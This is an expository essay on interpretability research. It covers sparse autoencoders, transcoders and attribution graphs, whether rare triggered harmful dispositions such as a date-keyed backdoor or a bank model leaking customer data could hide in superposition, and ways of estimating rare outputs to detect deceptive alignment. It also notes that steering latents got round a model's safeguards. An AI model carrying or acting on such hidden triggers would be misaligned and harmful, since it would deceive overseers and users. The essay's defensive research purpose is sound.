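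This is progress on listing a model's features, because nobody had to name these concepts beforehand. But the examples are selected successes, and the researchers set the strength of the interventions by hand. They also expected their list to be incomplete. Enlarging the dictionary became less efficient because a growing share of latents were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up about 2% of the smallest autoencoder, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The number of working latents therefore rose from about 1 million to 12 million, while the total rose 32-fold.

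### From activations to computation

A list of features does not show how a model gets from one to the next. Between two layers' latents lies a layer of neurons, and its effect on any connection changes with the input. A transcoder replaces that layer. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ is then

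$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot u_j).$$

The activity $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but $d_i\cdot u_j$ can be read from the transcoders' weights once and for all.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of all later neuron layers. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

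1. They replace the neuron layers with the transcoders.
2. For one chosen prompt, they add error terms that supply whatever the transcoders got wrong, and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words.
3. They compute how much each token, latent and error term contributes to each later latent and to the output. This produces a network of arrows, the attribution graph.
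4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output and interpret the rest.

For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote the matching initials, and from there to latents that promote "DAG".

The error terms make the replacement agree exactly with the original model on the chosen prompt, so this agreement does not show how good the explanation is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the agreement also holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The results below measure what the latents themselves capture.

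| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance reproduced in one layer's activations | at least 65% |
| 18-layer model | Error in reproducing the neuron layers' outputs | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Error in reproducing the neuron layers' outputs | 21.7% |
| 18-layer model | Same most likely next token, with no error terms | about 50% |
| 18-layer model | Influence on the output through latents alone | 61% |
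| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts on which the graph gave satisfying insight | about 25% |

The test behind the 50% was demanding because its prompts excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. The last figure is the researchers' own judgement of their case studies, and they call it hard to quantify. These percentages measure different things, so their average would not be the share of a model that can be read.

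Other researchers have since extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a version of Gemma 3 that handles images and text, and human experts still had to derive the final circuit from each graph. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model's circuits leave detectable traces in the structure of its graphs, and that these traces could help people check its reasoning step by step.

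### Errors that build up

Errors accumulate from step to step, which lowers the figure to 61%. At each step in the graph, about 80% of the influence comes from tokens and latents and 20% from error terms. The average path from the prompt to the output has 2.3 steps, so a rough estimate is $0.8^{2.3}\approx0.60$, close to the measured 61%. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the average path has 3.7 steps and the share per step is 78%, which gives an estimate of 40%, compared with a measured 37%. By the same arithmetic, a ten-step explanation would capture only about a tenth of the influence.

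Experiments on the original model show a similar decline. Ameisen and colleagues changed a latent's signal in both the original and the replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew quickly over the following layers, and the predicted size of the effects could be badly wrong. However, the graph's estimate of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the earlier latent off. The graphs are therefore useful for proposing mechanisms, which researchers must then test on the original model.

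The errors are also largest where someone checking a network for safety most needs help. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Their transcoders learned mostly from ordinary text, but someone trying to rule out a disposition also has to consider unusual text.

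Adding latents to an autoencoder only slowly reduces the share of variance it leaves unexplained. Shi and colleagues cite a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share is $0.186 + 2.708F^{-0.317}$ for $F$ latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, so a different method might get below it.

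### One concept, many latents

Sparse autoencoders often split a concept among several latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries produced more specific latents. They grouped related latents by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

Splitting can happen even when the data contain no finer features. In an example by Makelov and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, the data come from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly built dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two, for penalty weights up to about 7. So a large number of latents is not evidence that the data contain equally many features.

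In absorption, a latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover, as when a "loan" latent misses mortgages. Chanin and colleagues found this error in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which activated a separate latent instead. Across the autoencoders they tested, average absorption rates reached about 35%, and they rose as dictionaries became wider or sparser. These figures cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

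A reader who checks only a latent's strongest examples would not notice the cases it misses, since it may be right every time it is active. A latent for deception could similarly fail to activate on one particular kind of deception. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct each activation using only the first part of their dictionary, cut absorption on the spelling task from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance.

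### Different runs, different latents

If sparse autoencoders found the network's own features, two of them trained on the same data should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders with 32,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

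Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run responded to something unrelated. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run would find. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Older autoencoders with the sum penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of small dictionaries had reported over 90% agreement.

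The disagreement between runs may be less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but together they covered groups of directions that recurred across runs. In a synthetic example, the autoencoders reliably recovered the right small subspace, such as a plane, but learned different axes within it.

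This is reassuring for someone who wants the main features of a model's ordinary behaviour, but less so for someone who wants a complete list, because an effect that is small on average could be large on a few inputs.

### Dictionaries that barely learned

A dictionary can score well without recovering most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each of four types of autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK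 recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

They then trained restricted autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder directions did. In a looser version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

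The headline results compare restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones:

- **Interpretability**, meaning how well a description predicts a latent's activity: 0.87 against 0.90.
- **Probing**, meaning how well a single latent detects a named concept: 0.69 against 0.72.
- **Causal editing**, meaning whether changing latents alters one fact, such as a city's country, and leaves others alone: 0.73 against 0.72.

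These scores do not show that random directions are as good as learned ones. The causal-editing score comes from the looser version, and a decoder with fully fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62. It also explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. The looser version still leaves much room for learning. A direction made of 0.8 times its starting direction and 0.6 times a feature at right angles to it satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, while two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The unrestricted parts of the autoencoder also kept learning.

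But the result does weaken the evidence that trained dictionaries contain the network's own features, since three popular measures can't distinguish them from dictionaries that kept most of their random starting directions. Part of the reason is that among 73,728 latents, some will match a given concept by luck. People also tend to see patterns. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences. The annotators found one in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated single neurons of the language model BERT, 82% of those that most strongly activated random directions, and 14% of random sets.

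Other tests do separate learned dictionaries from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained small models on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. The best dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85. Dictionaries trained on a model with random weights scored 0.01, and linear probes scored 0.98. On a measure of how well single latents match individual facts about the board, the scores were 0.48, 0.11 and 0.98 respectively. So the dictionaries had learned something about chess, but much less than probes found when researchers knew what to look for. In the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, a dictionary with a random decoder also did much worse than a trained one at changing the model's answer.

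### What a perfect dictionary would leave

A tool that found every feature direction in a network and read every value correctly would avoid several of these failures. Dead latents and readings that are too low come from training the autoencoder. So does absorption, since Chanin and colleagues derived it for two features at right angles, with no superposition.

It is harder to tell why autoencoder runs disagree. Training may stop at different imperfect solutions, in which case a better method would settle the matter. But if a network uses a whole plane as one unit, no choice of axes within it is the right one. Engels and colleagues found days of the week arranged in a circle in several language models. In two of them, copying only the circular representation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. An autoencoder that represents each feature as a single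 direction needs several latents to cover such a circle. Others have shown that twelve separate but correlated features also form a circle when compressed into a few dimensions, so the evidence that the circle is a single feature remains disputed.

Even with a perfect dictionary of features, overlapping feature directions would produce weights that seem to connect two features but do nothing on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out such connections by weighting each one by how often its two latents were active together, and the strongest connections then made much more sense. But the filter removes any connection that matters only on text outside the sample, which is where a hidden disposition would appear. It also works poorly when one latent always prevents another from activating. Researchers would therefore still need a way to distinguish harmless overlap from connections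 that matter only on text they haven't sampled.

Attention would also remain unexplained. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because it had attended to the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so more accurate latents would not explain them, although a similar method for attention might.

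A transcoder may also reproduce every activation in its training data and still compute them differently from the network. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appear to reinforce each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder combines these steps into one, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model works by reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents its computation.

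Even after pruning, a graph for one short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections to read.

### Why researchers still use them

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, two dictionaries can differ and both be useful. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They did not test transcoders. If a new design clearly beat their restricted versions, they would count that as better evidence that it had learned real features.

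The usefulness of an autoencoder's dictionary of latents depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found that simple supervised methods detected 500 concepts named in advance better than autoencoder latents did. Kantamneni and colleagues tested cases where a dictionary might help most, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and ordinary probes still did better on average. Dictionaries are more useful when no one has a concept to test yet, because they provide candidates. A reader can then build a probe for a suspicious candidate to test it properly.

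The major groups describe their own tools as partial. Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, but the company cautioned that even 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features. Researchers from both companies and from EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode jointly replicated and extended the graph method, and published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models.

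Work in 2026 has also explored alternatives to sparse autoencoders, including parameter decomposition. In another approach, Wes Gurnee and colleagues built directions from how strongly an activation affects the chance that the model will say each word. For the concepts they tested, a combination of 16 such directions captured only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for the matching part of another concept brought the other concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Shi and colleagues note that nobody seems to have replicated the result, which comes from proprietary models. If it holds more widely, the share of variance that a dictionary explains is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour it explains.

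Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, expects interpretability to help with safety eventually, but says he has no success story yet. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals gave a warning. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects adversarial tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

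## Would a disposition that rarely acts be stored in superposition?

If a model learned a rarely active feature at all, it would probably store it along directions shared with other features. But honest training creates little pressure to learn a separate feature for a harmful disposition. Such a disposition could more easily come from an unusual combination of common features, or from interference that training never corrected. In each case it would be hard to find, mainly because it has no effect on the inputs that people examine.

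### The argument from rarity

Take again the bank's model that would give away another customer's details after some odd French message, and call the feature that marks such messages the trigger. The argument that superposition would hide this disposition runs as follows:

1. Sharing a direction costs least when a feature is rarely active.
2. A disposition that depends on an unusual context is rarely active.
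3. Training would therefore make the trigger share directions with other features, where a reader is least likely to notice it.

The arithmetic supports the claim about cost. In the two-feature example from Shi and colleagues, a layer with a single number stores two features with opposite signs and makes errors only when both are active. Let one feature be "is in French", active on 1 message in 100, and let the other be the trigger. If the two occur independently, the average squared errors are:

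| Use of the single dimension | Trigger in 1 message in 100 | Trigger in 1 message in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Trigger only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.00000002 |

Sharing with the rarer trigger costs almost nothing, but dropping that trigger costs almost nothing either. In both columns, sharing has a fiftieth of the loss of keeping French alone. The trigger's frequency cancels out of this comparison. If French has frequency $q$, the trigger has frequency $p$, and errors about the trigger count $V$ times as much as errors about French, sharing costs $(1+V)pq$ and dropping the trigger costs $Vp$. Sharing is therefore better when

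$$V > \frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is about 0.01 here, however rare the trigger is. A trigger that matters less than that is better dropped.

The loss also depends on which feature the trigger is paired with. A trigger that occurs only in French messages would collide with the French feature every time, so pairing them would give a loss of $2p$, twice the loss from dropping the trigger. A feature that never occurs in French messages, such as "is in German", would be a perfect partner because the two would never collide.

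An important feature might instead get a dimension to itself. In the same example, giving the dimension to the trigger alone is best only if $V$ exceeds $1/p - 1$, which is 99 for the more common trigger and 999,999 for the rarer one. Leaking a customer's details matters a great deal to the bank, but $V$ measures only how much errors about the trigger add to the training loss. The formula of Scherlis and colleagues gives a similar result, with the range of importances in which features share dimensions widening from a factor of about 50 at 1 input in 100 to about 500,000 at 1 in 1,000,000.

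### Would training learn the trigger?

These comparisons assume that training finds the best arrangement, but a very rare feature gives it little to work with. Weight decay can remove such a feature altogether. Suppose a layer stores a feature along a direction of squared length $s$, and the readout returns $s$ when the correct value is 1. With a decay penalty of strength $\lambda$, the feature adds

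$$p(1-s)^2 + \lambda s$$

to the loss. This is lowest at $s = 1 - \lambda/(2p)$, or at zero if $p$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, a trigger active on 1 message in 100 keeps 99.95% of its squared length, while any feature rarer than 1 in 200,000 disappears. Real training methods rescale their steps, so the cut-off in a large model could be quite different. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect in their toy model under strong decay.

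The context must also appear in the training data. In a training set of 100 million texts, a context found in one text per million would appear about 100 times, while one found in one text per billion would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. It is unclear how many occurrences are enough, but models do learn some rare things. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them.

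It is harder to explain why training would favour the disposition. A model that learns the London boroughs predicts text about London better, so the loss rewards this knowledge even though it is rarely useful. Nothing in an honest bank's training data rewards giving away customers' details after an odd message. The argument from rarity better explains how a network might store rare but useful knowledge than how it would acquire a harmful disposition.

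A harmful disposition could still arise as a side effect of learning something else. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that infers the current year from each input and behaves normally before 2032 but completely differently from then on. Training data from the past never contains the trigger, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model behaves once it is triggered.

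A model with such a disposition never behaves harmfully in training, but it estimates the date on every input, and its good behaviour depends on the result. The date estimate would be an ordinary, frequently active feature with many legitimate uses. Only the step from "it is 2032" to the harmful behaviour would be unusual. That step could be a neuron that stays at zero until several conditions hold together, like the neurons that compute "French and mortgage". Researchers could inspect the neuron's weights, but they would learn nothing from its activations until those conditions held.

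### Rare behaviour from common parts

Complex behaviour has to use common features. To give away another customer's details, the bank's model has to find an account, pick out an address and write a sentence in French, all of which it does every day. A reader who understood these abilities would understand most of the harmful behaviour.

The trigger may also be a combination of common features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need a dedicated feature for New York City if it has one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Similarly, "French", "poetry" and "mentions a lost card" might each be common, but all three almost never occur together. Even if every feature had an accurate label, the list of features would not show that this combination leads to a leak.

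A reader who can inspect the connections has a better chance. Hilton imagines finding three neurons, one that checks the president's name and two that check other details, and seeing from the model's internals that the harmful behaviour follows if all three are active. The reader wouldn't need to know which inputs activate each neuron. This is a hope for future methods, and the tangled connections in large models make it hard to achieve.

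Superposition is only part of the reason a rare trigger is hard to notice. Even a neuron that responded to nothing else would be silent in almost every sample. If the trigger were one token in a billion, the neuron would appear dead in about 99% of samples of 10 million tokens, the size Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents. Its silence could still prompt a reader to ask what its weights are for. But if a neuron shares the trigger with a common feature, such as French text, it is active often, so a reader labels it "French" and has no reason to look further.

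### Why label-free dictionaries miss rare concepts

Sparse autoencoders face the same trade-off as the network. They have a limited number of latents, and a latent for a rare concept does little to reduce the average error, so training tends to produce latents for common concepts.

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept must be for a dictionary to contain it. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated each one's frequency by searching text for its name. To test for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase that mentioned it and took the five most active latents. Claude then described each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept.

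For all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of working latents. The largest dictionary, with about 12 million working latents, therefore had an even chance of containing a concept that occurs about once in 12 million tokens. Rescaling frequency by the number of working latents put the results for the three dictionaries on roughly the same curve.

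We can extend this pattern to roughly estimate what it would take to find a rare trigger. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that an autoencoder needs 1,000 examples to learn a latent.

| Frequency of the concept | Expected occurrences in 10 million tokens | Working latents for an even chance | Tokens containing 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million tokens | 10 | about 1 million | 1 billion |
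| 1 in 100 million tokens | 0.1 | about 100 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion tokens | 0.01 | about 1 billion | 1 trillion |

If messages average 100 tokens, a trigger that appears in one message in a million and is active on only one token of that message is active on 1 token in 100 million. Finding it would take about eight times as many working latents as the largest dictionary had. The trigger would still occur about ten times a day in a model that handles 10 million messages a day.

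Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The rest may still be present in the reconstructed activations as combinations of other latents, so the lack of a dedicated latent does not show that the information is missing.

The measurements also covered only concepts with one-word names, and searching for a name produces some false matches, such as the verb "lead" in a search for the metal. A trigger with no name might behave differently. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the frequency in the model's training data or in the autoencoder's mattered, because the two mixtures were very similar. If the autoencoder's data mattered, a reader could train it on text where they already suspected a trigger. If they suspected French, and French made up 1 token in 100, training on French alone would make a French trigger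 100 times more common. A trigger active on 1 token in 100 million would then be active on 1 in a million, which a dictionary with a million working latents has an even chance of finding.

### Behaviour that training never stored

A disposition might not correspond to any stored feature. In superposition, many features that are weakly active at the same time can add up to a false reading of another. Suppose the bank's model has a feature for "this customer has proved their identity", which reads 1 when it is true, and the model ignores readings below 0.5. Suppose also that 200 unrelated features each overlap with it by 0.05 in the same direction. An ordinary message that fully activates five of them adds only 0.25. A strange message that activates all 200 at a tenth of their full strength adds

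$$200 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1,$$

as if the customer had proved their identity. The model would then hand over account details, although it contains no trigger and each of its features is harmless.

Under this possibility, training only has to leave the error uncorrected, which is easy if such messages never occur in the data, so there is no need to explain how training could reward a harmful disposition.

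Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to see that still make a network fail. They extended the experiments of Elhage and colleagues by training 30 toy networks, each storing 100 features in 20 dimensions, on data of varying sparsity. They then attacked each network with input changes 10% the size of the average input.

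Increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, except for a sharp dip in vulnerability where features settled into pairs with opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis also found an effect in the other direction when they trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. These networks were harder to attack and stored fewer features per dimension. In a direct comparison, the network with ordinary training had about twice as much average interference between features as the adversarially trained one.

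The evidence from a larger network covers only one of these directions. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. At a given level of sparsity, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that those versions have less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation. But the measure is indirect, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. Nobody could vary superposition directly in ResNet18 to test whether vulnerability changed as a result.

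They explain the difference informally by saying that ordinary training minimises average interference, while adversarial training minimises the worst case. There is also a limit to how worried the bank should be, because the harmful inputs in these experiments came from a search for the most damaging change, and interference from so many overlaps rarely adds up on ordinary inputs. An attacker writing a customer message can only choose words, which gives less freedom than changing feature values directly. A false reading would also often produce a mistake with no clear pattern instead of a coherent harmful act.

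Interference could still produce coherent behaviour if the affected feature controlled an existing ability. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. They also used latents to get round the model's safeguards. Interference would rarely be that strong, but these experiments show that changing a single feature can redirect a model's behaviour coherently.

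### Estimating the probability of a rare output

If a reader can't find a trigger, or the disposition has none, the reader could try to estimate how often the harmful output occurs. Random testing is of little use for this. If a million random messages produce no leak, the bank can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in a million, but it can't tell whether the rate is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion.

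Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for better methods of estimating such probabilities, using language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish or Python tokens, and ran about 4.3 billion samples of each to measure how often the model's top prediction was a particular token. They chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

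One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose an output needs a phrase that occurs in one input in a million. A tester could draw inputs so that the phrase occurs in one in ten, and count each success as only $1/100{,}000$. The estimate still averages one in a million, but the tester needs tens of samples, instead of millions, to see a success. Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose such inputs.

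The other approach extrapolates from ordinary activations. For each sample, Wu and Hilton split the activation just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other with everything else. They then paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target token. This method doesn't need an input that produces the target token, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

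Importance sampling beat extrapolation, and both beat random testing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined the same benchmark more closely and found weaknesses in both methods. On the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no successful input and returned zero. Extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

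Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on the final activations. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10 have a combined probability of 1 in a million. The method's estimates were more accurate on average, but it sometimes badly underestimated the probability because its assumed distribution of activations didn't match the real one. The older extrapolation method did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A bank worried about leaks might reasonably prefer that method, since a false alarm would do it less harm than a missed leak.

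Estimates like these could help with the fourth reading task, ruling out a disposition, because they concern the network's output and not how the network produces it. They would count a leak whether a stored trigger or interference caused it. Wu and Hilton suggest using them to look for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training. The tester would need a distribution of inputs that gives some small probability to every situation the model might meet.

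Hilton's talk gives an example of such a range. If nobody can write a convincing newspaper from 2032, a tester can randomise the details, including the president's name, so that some versions happen to look right to the model. If three details must match and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, one version in a billion would set off the behaviour. That is at the lower limit of what Wu and Hilton tested, and a fourth detail with the same odds would make the behaviour a thousand times rarer. The tester also has to define the harmful behaviour strictly enough that the estimate doesn't count harmless errors.

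Wu and Hilton's tests were much simpler than harmful behaviour in a deployed model would be. Their target was always a single token, whereas harmful behaviour would usually take many tokens and often several actions. They also drew the tokens in each input independently, so the inputs had little of the structure of real text. Hilton said in 2025 that searching for inputs still worked better than methods that use a model's internals. He also described a case where searching must fail, in which the trigger is any input that a cryptographic hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Checking whether a given input does this is quick, but finding one is not.

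## Are there problems that are hard on average though nobody designed them to be?

Such problems probably exist, although nobody has proved it. No known efficient method solves typical instances of several problems about random graphs, formulas and numbers, and no adversary arranged those instances. But these problems usually stop being hard once the hidden structure is strong enough or there is enough data, which limits what we can learn from them about trained networks.

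### A distribution, a solver and a success rate

A cryptographic hash function is hard to search because its designers made it so. To ask whether hardness can arise without a designer, we first need to define a typical instance. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, pair a yes-or-no question $L$ with a distribution $D_n$ over instances of each size $n$. A solver $A$ gives wrong answers with probability

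$$\Pr_{x\sim D_n}[A(x)\neq L(x)].$$

The problem is easy on average if some solver can keep this probability below any tolerance $\delta$ it is given, in time polynomial in $n/\delta$. Otherwise it is hard on average.

The definition counts failures instead of averaging running times, for a reason the cryptographer Adi Shamir gave in 1979. If an attacker can break a code quickly for two thirds of the keys but needs centuries for the rest, the average time is very long even though the code is insecure.

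A problem can be mildly hard in this sense if every efficient solver fails on at least 1% of instances. Encryption needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but can be efficiently reversed on no more than a negligible share of inputs. Theorists can turn a mildly hard problem into one where efficient solvers do little better than guessing, but they do it by deliberately combining many instances of the original problem.

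Average-case hardness also depends on the distribution of instances. If theorists allowed any distribution, a contrived one would make typical instances as hard as the worst ones, so they usually require that an efficient program can generate the instances. Ordinary training meets this requirement because it efficiently turns random starting weights and data into a network.

### Hidden answers and pure noise

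Some random instances contain a planted answer, which the solver has to detect or recover. In instances that are random throughout, the solver can look for the best structure that arose by chance, or try to prove that a certain structure is absent, which researchers call refutation. Ruling out a disposition resembles refutation, because the reader has to show that no input triggers it.

These tasks can differ in difficulty. Wein (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that refutation is at least as hard as detection, because a method that can prove a graph lacks the structure can also tell that graph from one with the structure planted in it.

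### A clique among a million people

Take 1,000,000 people and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether they know each other. A clique is a group in which everybody knows everybody else. The expected number of cliques of size $k$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2},$$

which is about 130 for $k=33$ and about 1 in 2,200 for $k=34$. Chance therefore produces cliques of up to about 33 people. The usual formula for large $n$, $2\log_2 n$, gives 40, but it ignores smaller terms that still matter at this size.

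In the planted clique problem, $k$ people are chosen at random and all introduced to one another, and the task is to find that group. According to *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025), Jerrum and Kučera first posed the problem in the 1990s.

A large planted clique is easy to find by counting acquaintances. An ordinary person knows about 500,000 others, give or take 500. Each member of the clique gains about $k/2$ acquaintances, since they already knew about half the group. With $k=10{,}000$ that is 5,000 extra, ten times the usual variation, so the 10,000 people with the most acquaintances are the clique. With $k=1{,}000$ each member gains only 500, which is within the usual variation.

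A better method pools the evidence from all the members, much as a linear probe does with neurons. It makes a table with 1 for each pair who know each other and −1 for each pair who don't, then computes the table's leading eigenvector, the direction in which it stretches vectors most. This works for groups as small as about $\sqrt n = 1{,}000$ people.

Guessing extends the method to somewhat smaller cliques. If you guess four members correctly and keep only the people who know all four, you keep the whole clique along with about a sixteenth of everyone else, about 62,500 people. The limit falls to $\sqrt{62{,}500}=250$. But the chance that four random people all belong to a clique of 250 is only about 1 in 260 trillion. For a clique of 100 you need seven correct guesses, and the chance is about 1 in $10^{28}$.

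Exhaustive search can find any clique too large to have occurred by chance, but its running time grows like $n^{O(\log n)}$, faster than any polynomial. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) states the planted clique conjecture as the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect a clique of size at most $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The conjecture is about how running time grows with $n$, so it does not strictly imply anything about a graph with exactly a million vertices.

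Much of the evidence comes from proofs that particular methods fail. One class of methods is low-degree polynomials, which include counting edges, triangles and other small patterns in the graph. Wein reports that these fail for cliques well below $\sqrt n$, and that many of the best known algorithms for such problems are of this type. *Sharp Thresholds Imply Circuit Lower Bounds* (2023) notes that random-walk search methods also fail at those sizes. Cryptographers trust the conjecture enough to use it, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases public-key encryption on it and another assumption. Still, Wein calls planted clique "among the easiest of the hard problems", because exhaustive search takes only slightly longer than polynomial time.

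Even when nobody plants a clique, there is a gap between the largest cliques that exist and the largest that known efficient methods find. A greedy search picks a person, discards everyone who doesn't know them, and repeats. Each step halves the pool, so a pool of a million people runs out after about 20 steps, although cliques of 33 exist. In 1976 Richard Karp asked whether any efficient method could find cliques larger than the greedy search's by a fixed percentage as $n$ grows, and nobody has found one.

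### Formulas that nobody can refute

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". An assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with $n$ variables and $m$ random clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is $2^n(7/8)^m$. This falls below 1 once $m$ exceeds about $5.2n$. In experiments, the actual switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable occurs near $m = 4.26n$.

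Above the switch, it is safe to guess that a random formula is unsatisfiable. Refuting it means proving this for the formula at hand, without ever wrongly rejecting a satisfiable one. More clauses make this easier, because contradictions become easier to expose. For a million variables, and ignoring constant factors, the picture that Bogdanov and Trevisan give is:

- From about 4.26 million clauses, nearly every formula is unsatisfiable.
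- From about 250 million ($n^{7/5}$), short proofs of this exist for most formulas, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently.
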